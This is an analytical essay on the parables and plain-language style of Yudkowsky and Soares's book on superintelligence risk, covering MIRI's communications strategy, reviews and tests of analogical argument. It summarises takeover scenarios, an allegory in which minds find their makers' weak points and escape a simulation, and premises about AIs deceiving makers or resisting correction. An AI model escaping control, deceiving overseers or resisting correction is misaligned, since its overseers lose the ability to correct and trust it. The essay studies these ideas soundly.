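# Parables and Plain Language in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

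## The book, its authors and its intended readers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They argue that an AI far smarter than people would kill everyone, and that governments should stop anyone from building one. Little, Brown and Company published the book in the United States on September 16, 2025. Bodley Head published the British edition two days later with the subtitle *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*.

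The authors had been making versions of this argument for years, mostly online and mostly to technical readers. They wrote their first mass-market book differently, using everyday words, opening chapters with invented stories, and telling the extinction as fiction in three chapters. Much of the technical detail is on a companion website.

### MIRI and its turn to the public

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute switched to working on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

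MIRI then tried several plans over nearly two decades. It built a community of people worried about existential risk, moved to theoretical research in 2013, and started a more engineering-heavy research program in 2017. Soares, who had worked at Microsoft and Google and is now MIRI's president, wrote in December 2020 that the 2017 program had "largely failed".

For most of this time MIRI spoke to people who might do technical work, and some of them went on to do the work it feared. Yudkowsky and Soares say so in a passage of their introduction quoted in *Book Review*, a long commentary with many extracts from the book. At a conference, MIRI introduced two founders of what became Google DeepMind to their first major funder. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

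In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. Bourgon says it did so because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public had turned out to be more receptive than its staff expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME that March, which called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

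Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, disagreed with the new order of priorities. In a footnote to Bourgon's update, she argued that research remained the institute's real advantage beyond the short term. She thought technical argument was missing, ideally supported by experiments and written for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at the labs. She contrasted this with philosophical argument for the general public, which is a fair description of the book MIRI later produced.

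### The argument and the shape of the book

The central term is superintelligence, by which the authors mean an AI that outperforms every human at almost every mental task. Their case, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) lays out at greater length, comes to this:

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI companies do not design the insides of their systems. They run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the finished system will behave in new conditions. Training rewards success, and a system that succeeds at hard tasks comes to act as though it wants things, which may not match what its trainers had in mind. Similarly, evolution favored people who sought out energy-rich food, but they developed a sweet tooth and invented sucralose, a sweetener with no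 energy in it. A superintelligence with strange wants would not have to hate people to destroy them. It would use the resources they live on for other things, and they would lose the contest as surely as a person loses at chess to a strong program. Nobody would get a second try, because the first failure would kill everyone. The book therefore calls for every country to join a ban on building more capable AI.

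Under the proposed ban, international monitors would watch all the computing power that could train such systems. The authors suggest a threshold so low that a private person could not legally keep nine of the best AI chips of 2024 in a garage.

The title omits two conditions that Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) attach to their claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: the builders use something like current techniques, and they understand AI about as poorly as people do today. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not exaggerating for effect. MIRI holds that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, and wants humanity to wait until someone knows how to do it safely. A reader who knows only the cover could easily take the book as a case against ever building it. The *Book Review* commentary accepts most of the argument but adds a "probably" before "dies".

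In the introduction, Yudkowsky and Soares also explain why they give no dates. They distinguish "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". When superintelligence will arrive and how it would defeat humanity are hard calls, and they do not commit to an answer on either. They say that what happens afterward is an easy call. Their chess comparison makes the same point, since a spectator can be sure that the program will win without knowing any of its moves. Disputing a date or a detail of the plot therefore does not refute the thesis, but a skeptic also has no near-term forecast to check.

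Yudkowsky and Soares arranged the book in three parts:

| Part | Chapters |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Hard Calls and Easy Calls |
| I. Nonhuman Minds | 1. Humanity's Special Power; 2. Grown, Not Crafted; 3. Learning to Want; 4. You Don't Get What You Train For; 5. Its Favorite Things; 6. We'd Lose |
| II. One Extinction Scenario | 7. Realization; 8. Expansion; 9. Ascension; Coda |
| III. Facing the Challenge | 10. A Cursed Problem; 11. An Alchemy, Not a Science; 12. "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist"; 13. Shut It Down; 14. Where There's Life, There's Hope; Closing Words |

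Part I presents the general argument, Part II is the fictional story, and Part III covers why the problem is so hard and what to do about it. The book is about 60,000 words, or 235 pages before the references. A QR code at the end of each chapter links to that chapter's page on the companion website. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Resources for Introduction*, the first of those pages, that they wrote the book to stand on its own and put background and further detail online.

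Two devices recur throughout the book. A parable is a short invented story that makes one point about something else. An analogy is an argument that what is true of one case is true of another because the two are alike in relevant ways. The sucralose example is an analogy, and it supports a conclusion about AI only to the extent that training an AI resembles natural selection. Stephen Fry, the actor and writer, praised the authors' "gift for analogy, metaphor and parable" in an endorsement that MIRI used to promote the book, so the institute evidently saw these devices as a selling point.

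### The communications strategy of May 2024

The book's form follows from MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*, a plan by the institute's communications manager that MIRI published in May 2024. The plan's objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

MIRI expects politicians to trade concessions until any bill on AI is too weak to matter. It thinks legislators will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they come to believe that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. On this view, campaigning for a particular clause in a bill is not much use, and somebody has to explain the danger well enough to convince people who have never studied AI.

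Policymakers and their staff are the main audience. MIRI judged that addressing them alone would be expensive and probably insufficient, because some lack the background to check the claims or even reason about them in depth. So it also wants to reach the people policymakers turn to for advice, especially those with experience in national security who are used to thinking carefully about risk. It did not expect to win over a large majority of the officially recognized "AI experts" or think it had to. The general public matters because elected politicians want to please their constituents.

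Technical readers are still an intended audience, but for a different reason. They are MIRI's most committed advocates and the hardest to talk out of their views, and MIRI says only they can hold its reasoning to a high standard. For everyone else, the team mostly planned introductory, "101-level material".

Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay inside the Overton window (the range of opinions considered acceptable in public), and save up MIRI's credibility. MIRI refused, and wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the window. It argued that other organizations were already taking the pragmatic line, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. It also thought that audiences notice when someone is managing them, and that a request this large needs a full explanation. It accepted that some people might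 discount its views or stop inviting it in the short term.

MIRI had little data behind this judgment. In the same document, it concedes that the effect of op-eds, podcasts and interviews is hard to measure. In a fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) was still looking to hire someone to find out which kinds of communication and argument work.

The strategy also explains why MIRI wanted a book. It divides the team's work into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content, such as a website or a book, is what the team expects to stay useful for several years. Wave content responds to the news and appears on social media and in the press. MIRI pictures someone who hears about the danger on a talk show, looks it up, reads the website or the book, and then subscribes to a newsletter to keep following the subject. When the team mapped this cycle, it found gaps almost everywhere and decided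 to start with rock content.

Its list of possible projects included "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and a detailed online reference for the nuance and complexity that the book would have to leave out. MIRI therefore planned to pair a simple book with a large supplement well over a year before publication. It has continued to treat the book as lasting material. For 2026, MIRI planned to produce less new material and help other people use what it already had, and that year it gave away 1,000 copies of the e-book.

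### Paring the text down

Work on the book was probably under way by the time the strategy appeared. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) describes 18 months of mostly unseen effort, which puts the start at around March 2024. In May 2025, one contributor recalled reading an early draft a year earlier. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) mentions a forthcoming book among the institute's current projects.

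Soares announced the book in May 2025 on LessWrong, a forum whose regulars know MIRI's views well. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, he told them that the contents would not shock them and that the book was for a broad audience. Many people are alarmed about AI, he wrote, and many of them are afraid of sounding alarmist, a worry that became the title of chapter 12. He hoped the book would change that and bring the conversation into the mainstream.

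Bensinger made the same diagnosis on MIRI's site in *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book*. Too few people know of the danger, and some who do keep quiet for fear of looking silly. A good explanation would be enough to address the ignorance, but to address the silence, the book also has to persuade readers that other people will understand the argument.

The contributor who had seen the early draft made this point in the comments under Soares's post. The contributor wrote that Soares and his colleagues had spent the year "relentlessly paring and grinding this text", and that they wanted readers both to understand it and to feel that their neighbors and political leaders could too. The contributor suggested pitching it to friends as a book that "your representative and your mother can both understand".

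MIRI tested the text on the same sort of reader. A commenter asked whether anyone had shown it to informed skeptics, meaning people who know AI and accept some risk but don't believe the title's unqualified claim. Soares replied that the focus groups had been more like "completely uninformed folks". He said that he and his colleagues had spent plenty of time arguing with informed skeptics, and that this material would go into the online resources. Another commenter guessed that more than a hundred people of varied views had read the book and sent comments, and that some of these had shaped it. Skeptics may well have seen drafts, then, but Yudkowsky and Soares did not set out to satisfy them.

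One participant in the thread under *Eliezer and I wrote a book* thought this choice had a drawback. They argued that a writer who works hard at eloquent allegories for a mass audience may never write the plain explanation that would convince specialists, whose support a campaign for an international treaty would badly need. MIRI's answer is the supplement, and whether that is enough depends on whether specialists read it.

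The release-day post states the broadest aim, which was to get everyone talking, not just policymakers and technical people. In the 2024 strategy, the public mattered chiefly as a source of pressure on politicians. In the book itself, the authors hope to rally both "key decision-makers and regular people". MIRI describes the book's core function as raising an alarm, and says that producing and promoting it cost far more than it earned.

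The people best able to check the argument are therefore poor judges of the writing. In *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a MIRI employee outside the communications team calls the book measured and much more accessible than Yudkowsky's other work, which the employee admits can strike people as arrogant. *Book Review* says the book will probably persuade readers, but adds that this is hard to judge from outside the target audience. Collier's much less friendly review, *More Was Possible*, also finds the book more accessible than what came before, but less coherent. She writes that it addresses the "sane and happy majority" who have not read millions of words about AI safety, and that she cannot begin to guess whether it will convince them.

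## How the chapter-opening parables are built

The book introduces several of its main arguments with a short invented story. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their introduction that they hope the parables will help "convey some points more simply than otherwise", a line MIRI (2025) quoted to promote the audiobook.

### Which chapters have one

Reviewers tend to overstate the number of parables. In The Washington Post, Grace Byron wrote that each chapter begins with one, and the *Book Review* in the newsletter Changing Lanes starts from the same claim. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote more carefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nearly every chapter either opens with an allegory or is itself fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares promise parables only in "many of the chapters". The count below is about six chapters out of fourteen, or nine including the three that make up the Sable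 story.

| Chapter | Opening story | Point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Humanity's Special Power | Gods play a game with species as their pieces, and the god of an unimpressive ape expects to win | Intelligence beats claws, armor and poison |
| 2. Grown, Not Crafted | Probably none | |
| 3. Learning to Want | Probably the chess-playing professors | A capable machine behaves as though it wants things |
| 4. You Don't Get What You Train For | Two aliens observe Earth from above | Knowing what a process rewards does not tell you what its products will like |
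| 5. Its Favorite Things | Alien birds care how many stones lie in their nests | Most possible minds do not want what we want |
| 6. We'd Lose | Aztec warriors do not know that guns exist | The stronger side can win by means the weaker side has never imagined |
| 7 to 9 | None (one continuous story) | |
| 10. A Cursed Problem | None (space probes, Chernobyl, computer security) | |
| 11. An Alchemy, Not a Science | A young alchemist takes up a deadly offer from the King | AI companies are gambling with other people's lives on a craft they do not understand |
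| 12. "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist" | None (the true story of leaded gasoline) | |
| 13. Shut It Down | None (the Second World War) | |
| 14. Where There's Life, There's Hope | None (a flight attendant who survived a six-mile fall) | |

Chapter 3 is the best fit for the "bumbling, chess-playing professors", but this is a guess, because Byron mentions them without saying where they appear. The chapter is about what it means for a machine to want something. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the companion website, explains that an AI "wants" something in the sense that it steers reliably toward some outcome, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. This is not a claim that it has human feelings. A good chess program does the same on a small scale. Summaries of chapter 2 concentrate on how companies train AI and mention no story.

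The parables are concentrated in Part I, which has to explain things that no reader has seen. Part III mostly uses real events. Chapter 12 tells of Thomas Midgley, who discovered at General Motors that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, suffered lead poisoning twice, and kept playing down the risk in public. In *AI Book Club recording of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (Johnson, 2026), a member of the reading group called such episodes "real world parables". They serve a similar purpose to the invented parables, but readers can check a story like Midgley's for themselves.

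Invented scenes also appear inside the chapters. Besides its two aliens, chapter 4 has a series of vignettes about an AI named Mink and the fictional company that trains it. Barnett and colleagues put the passage about the aliens at roughly 800 words and the Mink vignettes at more than 1,400. In chapter 11, a worried mother questions a "Bright Eager Optimistic Engineer" about the safety of a rocket. The engineer sees no reason why it should explode, then mentions experts who put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, and the mother flees.

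### The Correct-Nest parable

The story that opens chapter 5 is the clearest example of how the book uses the form. Its characters are intelligent alien birds who care a great deal about exactly how many stones lie in a nest. Byron describes them discussing the best number, which for the birds is a serious question with right and wrong answers.

A human reader can see that the birds' taste follows a rule, since they favor prime numbers of stones, and that nothing in the universe at large makes the rule matter. Another species could be just as clever, and even know all about prime numbers, without ever thinking to count its stones. This is hard for the birds to appreciate because, to them, the correctness seems to belong to the stones.

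The story leaves the reader asking whether intelligent beings on other planets would keep their homes this way. The book answers as soon as the parable ends. It says that most alien species, if they evolved in roughly the usual way, "probably would not choose" a civilization in which the stones in every home came to some large prime, because too many other ways of living are open to them. It calls this prediction an "easy call", a phrase also used in the introduction, and compares it to expecting your next lottery ticket to lose. You can expect that without knowing the winning numbers, just as you can make the prediction about aliens without knowing what they do like.

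The next paragraph begins with "Similarly" and contains the claim that most powerful AIs, if made by any method remotely like the current ones, would not choose to build "a future full of happy, free people".

The two predictions have the same structure, with AIs in place of alien species, training methods in place of evolution, and happy, free people in place of the stones. The last substitution matters most. The reader has just readily agreed that the birds' idea of a correct nest is only their own taste, and now has to say what makes human happiness different. The natural reply is that any sufficiently intelligent mind would see that happiness is good, but the parable makes this sound foolish before the reader can say it, because the birds took their own standard for granted and could say the same about thirteen stones.

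Without the story, the authors would have had to answer that objection directly. People who hear that a machine might not value human life often assume that a smarter machine would be wiser. Yudkowsky himself believed something like this when he helped found MIRI. It is easier to believe that intelligence leads to one's own values than to another creature's ideas about nests.

The wording also gets firmer as it moves from birds to machines. The sentence about aliens contains both "most" and "probably". The first sentence about AI keeps "most" but drops "probably". Two sentences later, the book says that these machine minds "will not be born with preferences much like ours", with neither qualifier. The sentence in between assures the reader that the authors don't say this because they "get a kick out of being bleak". A reader absorbed in the story could easily miss the change. The lottery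 comparison supports the confident version only if training an AI resembles drawing a ticket, which the parable assumes without argument.

### The pattern, and what the reader knows

The other parables in Part I follow much the same plan. Each story has an unfamiliar point of view and a character with a mistaken belief that the reader might well hold in the same position. The reader can see the mistake and draws the right conclusion while the story is still about birds or gods. The chapter then applies that conclusion to AI.

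The parables work because the reader knows something the characters don't. In chapter 1, each god sponsors a family of species in a game. About two million years ago, the god of the hominids announces that the game is nearly won. The scorpion-god asks how, since these apes have no armor, claws or poison, and the hominid-god points to their brains. The scorpion-god's doubt is reasonable given the evidence it has. But the reader knows that hominids went on to take over the planet, and is therefore ready to believe that another unimpressive-looking newcomer with a better mind can do the same.

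In chapter 4, the reader has the advantage of having eaten ice cream. An alien who had studied human evolution closely could work out that people would crave fat and sugar for energy, and salt to keep the body's salinity steady. Bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits those cravings at least as well as ice cream does, but hardly anybody eats it. The book argues that someone who knew a great deal about how an AI was trained might similarly predict the general direction of its preferences and still have no idea what it would do once it could have whatever it liked.

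The Aztec parable reverses the reader's position more sharply than the other parables do. Byron describes warriors who are unaware of guns, which every reader knows about. The authors then put the reader in the warriors' place. In a passage that Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes in its *Book Review*, they guess that a superintelligence would arrive with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible". A reader who asks exactly how an AI could defeat an army is asking the question an Aztec might have asked. The parable doesn't answer it, and its point is that the lack of an answer should not reassure anyone.

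Critics of the book may find its parables hard to argue with. Barnett and colleagues, who think the book's whole case is wrong, complain that it is closer to an extended metaphor than an argument and has no clearly stated premises. In the Correct-Nest parable, the unstated premise is the one needed to justify the word "Similarly", and readers usually supply it without noticing.

### The alchemist and his sister

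The parable in chapter 11, set in a medieval fantasy town, departs far from the plan. The King offers vast riches to anyone who can turn lead into gold, but if an alchemist tries and fails, the King will execute him and everyone in his hometown. A young alchemist who has had some partial successes concludes that he is the best candidate and decides to go.

His sister begs him not to, because he will get them all killed. He is unmoved, so she proposes that the city elders stop every alchemist from going. He calls this impractical. A member of Johnson's reading group remembered him asking whether she really thinks their leaders could agree on anything. He also insists that no principle of alchemy proves he cannot succeed.

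This parable has no aliens and not much of a puzzle, and almost every detail has a counterpart in the AI industry. The partial successes are today's models, the hometown is humanity, and the elders are the governments that MIRI wants to sign a treaty. The brother makes the arguments that the book attributes to AI developers: someone will do it anyway, I am more careful than the rest, a ban is unrealistic, and nobody has shown that it can't be done. The reader sides with the sister from the beginning, and the mistake belongs to the people the book criticizes, whereas the reader of the Correct-Nest parable is liable to share the characters' mistake.

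The parables also lead to different kinds of conclusions: the one about the birds to a prediction about what machines will want, and the one about the alchemist to a judgment about how people are behaving. That judgment doesn't depend on knowing that the alchemist will fail, because he can't know he will succeed and the townspeople never agreed to the bet. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is fairly small could therefore reject the bird parable and accept the alchemist one.

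Here, too, the reader knows more than the characters. No alchemist ever turned lead into gold, because no chemical reaction can. The comparison is harsher than it looks because it gives the brother no chance. It still leaves room for MIRI's view that somebody might learn to build superintelligence safely one day. Physicists can now turn lead into tiny amounts of gold with particle accelerators, using a science that the alchemist could not have reached by trying harder at alchemy. The book introduces this idea at the end of chapter 10, where it compares trying to align a superintelligence using current knowledge to 12th-century alchemists trying to build a nuclear reactor in deep space and get it right the first time.

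The move from the story to AI takes longer than a single "Similarly". The chapter title has already called AI an alchemy, and after the story the book discusses Elon Musk's plan for a truth-seeking AI and the assurances of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that engineers will simply design AIs to be submissive. It places this thinking at the "stage of folk theory". Readers have just met the alchemist, so they are likely to think Musk and LeCun sound like him.

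Two members of Johnson's group singled out this story as one they liked. One best remembered the line about the leaders, and the other the alchemist's conviction that he could do it. Neither mentioned the technical side of alchemy or AI. Two readers prove little, but both remembered the political quarrel, the part the authors most need a general reader to remember.

### The narrator's asides

The narrator of the parables often interrupts. The story of the gods begins by inviting the reader to imagine it, "though of course nothing like this ever happened, it being just a parable". The aside mainly sets the tone of a storyteller who knows the conventions of fables and wants the reader to notice. It also warns the reader not to take the story as evidence, though nobody would have believed in a scorpion-god anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar warning after the Sable story, where they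 say that its details are illustrations and only its ending is a prediction.

Transformer's reviewer conceded that the parables often make their point effectively, but found them tiresome and "needlessly self-referential". The reviewer, who wanted the book to succeed, also criticized its convoluted sentences and smug manner. One commenter replied that the book was quite readable, but acknowledged that years of reading Yudkowsky's blog might have prepared them for his style.

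The Changing Lanes review makes its criticism through its own parable. An adventurer finds a djinn sealed in a brass vessel, and an old sage warns her that everyone will die if she breaks the seals. She sensibly asks why the djinn would want anything, when a key opens a lock without wanting to, and whether she could test it with small requests first. The sage only repeats his warning, and midway through the solemn dialogue he starts to talk like someone on social media, saying "spoiler alert: opening the bottle goes badly".

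The pastiche is unfair in places, since Yudkowsky and Soares do give reasons why a capable AI would come to want things, but it is perceptive about the parable form. Whoever writes a parable also writes the skeptic's lines. They gave the alchemist poor arguments and his sister good ones, while the reviewer gave the skeptic the good arguments and produced the same kind of story in support of the opposite view.

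The sage's slang is a joke about the book's understatement, which the reviewer found in both the stories and the ordinary prose. The book calls a nuclear holocaust "a bad day", for example. The reviewer thinks the understatement will put off the politicians and officials the book is meant to move, because it marks the authors as members of an online subculture that finds earnestness embarrassing. A commenter was less sure, noting that politicians also spend plenty of time on Twitter.

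Other readers enjoyed what these reviewers disliked. In Johnson's group, which met in March 2026, one member found the parables off-putting and thought they made the argument less cogent. Another called them a "bright spot". She had read several books about AI that all disagreed, her brain felt "like mush", and she was glad to be told a story. She still didn't know what she thought of the argument. Johnson first thought the book was "just a bunch of parables", which anyone could twist in any direction, but he grew more forgiving when he considered that specialists had probably been having these arguments for years.

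Another member of the group linked the style to older ways of arguing, such as allegory and the fairy tale, and enjoyed the book more once he saw it that way. Readers may react differently to the asides depending on whether they thought they were reading a fairy tale, where the narrator can chat to the audience, or a policy book, where the narrator usually can't.

### Yudkowsky's earlier fables

Yudkowsky was writing parables like these long before he had a mass-market publisher. His *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), a fable about a species "whose passion was sorting pebbles into correct heaps", is an obvious forerunner of the stones in the nests. The Pebblesorters all agree that nothing is more important, but they can't say what makes a heap correct. They once fought a great war over heaps of 1,957 pebbles, which ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19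 and the side that favored 1,957 reluctantly gave way.

The reader can work out that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, which the Pebblesorters cannot. A heap of 1,957 is incorrect because 1,957 is 103 times 19. The narrator, who often undercuts himself, already does so here by saying that the species may have been biological or synthetic, or "perhaps were only a dream".

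The changes in the 2025 version suggest what the authors thought a general reader needed. In 2008 Yudkowsky wondered whether the obsession had come from "Fisherian runaway sexual selection", in which a mating preference and the trait it favors exaggerate each other over generations, as with the peacock's tail. In the book, the creatures are birds and the stones are in their nests, so their strong feelings about the stones seem natural enough without the theory. The Pebblesorters of the 2008 story also argue about whether an AI would build correct heaps simply because it was intelligent. In chapter 5, the authors make the comparison with AI in their own voice after the story ends, so the reader has only the birds to think about until then.

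*That Alien Message*, also from 2008, gives the reader a different role. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that looks like a binary message, while careful, prestigious thinkers blog that calling it one would be presumptuous. In Arthur Frost's adaptation, *That Alien Message The Animation*, which Yudkowsky reviewed, humanity discovers that it lives in a simulation run by less intelligent beings from a five-dimensional world. Over millions of subjective years, people study these beings' messages and technology, find the weak points, get self-replicating machines built outside the simulation, and finally escape.

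The humans in this story stand for the AI, and the slow creatures outside for its makers. A reader who cheers for the escape has taken the AI's side and understood its reasons without imagining any malice. The parables that open the book's chapters don't seem meant to have this effect. The Aztecs are on the losing side, the birds are parochial, and the alchemist is a danger to his neighbors. The book doesn't tell a story from the winning AI's side until the one about Sable.

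In November 2025, two months after the book came out, Yudkowsky posted another parable, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, set in Skewers, a small town proud of its chess club. A local player, Mr. Humman, ends up committed to a game against a visiting International Master because everyone around him assumes he will play. The visitor is named Mr. Assi, which adds one letter to ASI, the usual abbreviation for artificial superintelligence.

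Yudkowsky's regular readers regard his long allegorical dialogues about AI as a genre, and one reader put their typical length at 20,000 words. The parable about two aliens that opens chapter 4 is much shorter, at about 800 words.

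## Whether the parables support the argument or only illustrate it

A parable can explain what a claim means. It can also show that something is possible, since one coherent example refutes the claim that it could never happen. It can even give the reader a reason to think something is likely, but that is much harder, because a writer can invent an example of almost anything.

The Correct-Nest parable explains its claim very well. Readers who follow the birds' argument about stones can picture a clever creature with no interest in what people value. The parable also makes a good case that such a creature is possible, based partly on a real example. The reader is intelligent and understands prime numbers but has no wish to count stones, so intelligence alone can't make anyone share the birds' taste.

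But Yudkowsky and Soares then write that most powerful AIs would not choose a future full of happy, free people. "Most" makes this a claim about likelihood, and whether the parable of the birds supports it depends on how closely the birds' situation resembles that of an AI company.

### Tests for an argument by analogy

To judge an argument by analogy, a reader has to compare the familiar case with the one in question. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the "positive analogy" and the known differences the "negative analogy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the similarities generally don't guarantee the conclusion, and they may support it strongly or hardly at all.

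In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but it is unclear how having a moon makes life more likely. The pharmacologist Schaumann had a better argument in 1934. He was testing a compound with a chemical structure similar to morphine's, and it made mice curve their tails into an S, which only morphine was known to do. He guessed that it would also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed that it did.

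Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, proposes a standard that separates these two cases. A good argument by analogy must state a clear relationship within the familiar case that could also hold elsewhere. For example, a drug's chemical structure affects what it does in both mice and people. Surface resemblance matters much less. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not they are alike. So the fact that computers aren't birds is no objection to the parable.

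"Plausible" can mean that an idea deserves investigation, or that it is probable to some degree. Darwin thought the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", which was enough to justify looking further. The Correct-Nest parable easily meets that standard. The claim about most AIs needs stronger support, and nobody can test it on a few superintelligences first. In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran notes that people tend to use analogies when they don't yet understand a subject well enough to make stronger arguments.

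Daniel Dennett's idea of an intuition pump provides another test. He coined the term in 1980 while criticizing John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules he doesn't understand. An intuition pump draws out a judgment by directing attention to some features of a case and away from others. Dennett didn't think all intuition pumps were bad, and he built many himself. His advice, which he credited to Douglas Hofstadter, was to treat the story as a device with knobs and turn them. If changing a detail reverses the judgment, the judgment depended on that detail, and the reader should check whether the real case shares it.

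### From the birds to the machines

Getting from "most species would not want prime-numbered nests" to "most AIs would not want flourishing humans" takes several premises, most of which are not in the story.

| Premise | Does the story supply it? |
|---|---|
| A mind can be very intelligent without sharing the observer's values | Yes |
| Most species would not want prime-numbered nests | Partly. Readers agree because of what they already know about animals |
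| Among all the things a mind could want, happy, free people are as narrow a target as prime-numbered nests | No. The choice of stones suggests it, and the authors argue for it in the supplement |
| Current training methods do not steer an AI to that target | No. The authors argue for it in chapter 4 |
| A powerful AI has lasting preferences and acts on them | No. The authors argue for it in chapter 3 |
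| Happy, free people are not a good means to something else the AI wants | No. The authors argue for it later in chapter 5 |

Someone who reads the book in order has therefore already seen a case for two of the missing premises, so the parable is stronger in the book than on its own. *Resources for Chapter 4*, on the companion website, lists the questions the chapter covers, including why an AI trained to be helpful would end up wanting the "wrong" things.

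The parable works because a prime number of stones is no use to other species. If the birds cared instead about keeping their nests dry, it would be easy to predict that many other species would want the same, since damp is bad for eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares think that flourishing people would be as useless to an AI as the stones are to other species. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* describes an AI that loves symmetry. People are roughly symmetrical and make a lot of wheels, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into far more symmetrical things. Even if it had an odd taste for human bodies, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources, much as farmers pack in hens to get more eggs. This is a strong argument that people shouldn't count on being useful to an AI, but it leaves open whether an AI might value them for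 their own sake.

The other species' origin is a more important detail to vary. Suppose the birds had made this species themselves, brought it up on everything birds have ever written about nests, and rewarded it whenever it laid out thirteen stones. Predicting that it would have no interest in correct nests would no longer be an easy call. The aliens in the book's prediction have no connection with the birds, whereas AI companies train their systems on human writing and try to make them care about people. The parable leaves out this difference, which is the biggest one between the two cases.

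*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar change to chapter 4's comparison with evolution. It argues that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeders know what they want, and they have made dogs much friendlier than wolves.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this outside the parable. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they point out that predicting people is different from resembling them. You don't have to get drunk to predict what a drunk person will say, and an AI needn't become friendly to imitate friendly people. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, they allow that such concepts might get mixed into an AI's drives, but doubt that the resulting jumble would be good for anyone.

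Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the differences between evolution and training make kindness less likely in an AI. Natural selection had to fit the instructions for a human into about 750 megabytes of DNA. That left no room for a complete guide to lying, so genes that made people real friends were a more compact way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's numbers during training, can store an enormous number of conversational patterns and doesn't need that shortcut. This is a much better argument than the parable, because it gives a cause of human kindness and a reason to expect that cause to be missing in an AI. It is also speculative, and the authors say biologists are still exploring guesses about how these traits evolved. They recommend using biological analogies "with care".

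### The counting objection

One lay reader on LessWrong took the passage after the parable to be making a counting argument, that an AI could want far more things that are bad for people than good for them, so it will probably want something bad. The critics Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have argued that such arguments provide no evidence. The reader thought this went too far, since a narrow target is easier to miss than a broad one, but didn't see how a counting argument could show that developers aiming at the target will miss it.

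Another participant called this a "random potshot" fallacy, because it treats every possible mind as equally likely. A third asked whether the real question was how well people can guide an AI. The reply was that an argument for doom also requires the assumption that the AI resists correction, deceives its makers or becomes powerful very quickly.

The chance of getting good preferences depends heavily on how strongly training favors them, as some invented numbers show. If one in a million possible sets of preferences were good for people, training that picked a set at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of picking a good one. If training instead favored each good set over each bad one by a factor of a million, the chance would be about one half. We can't learn how large that factor is by counting the sets. The lottery comparison rests on the unargued assumption that it is small.

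The authors' best reply is that near misses don't count. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, returns to the birds and predicts that some reader will bring forty-one stones into the house just to prove a point. People can develop a slight preference for almost anything they hear about. An AI might likewise develop a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", a phrase that must come up in its training data, and spend a billionth of the universe's resources on it.

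Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would pick up preferences so freely, but they accept the idea for the sake of argument and describe what could still go wrong. The AI might grant every wish until someone wishes for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes. They offer these as examples, not predictions. The examples show that "caring a little" covers many bad outcomes, but they don't show how likely any of them is.

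Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that developers wouldn't have to list every human value and weigh it correctly, because in principle they could build an AI that wants to do what people mean. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is far beyond current methods, especially for companies in a race, but that is a claim about engineering, and the number of possible preferences does little to support it.

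### The same step without a story

MIRI makes the case in plain prose in *The Problem*, an essay that appeared on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong in August. The essay uses the lottery comparison too. MIRI says that someone who knows nothing about the outcome shouldn't call good and bad equally likely, any more than a ticket holder should expect to win half the time. In its view, most of the "lottery tickets" humanity could draw are losers.

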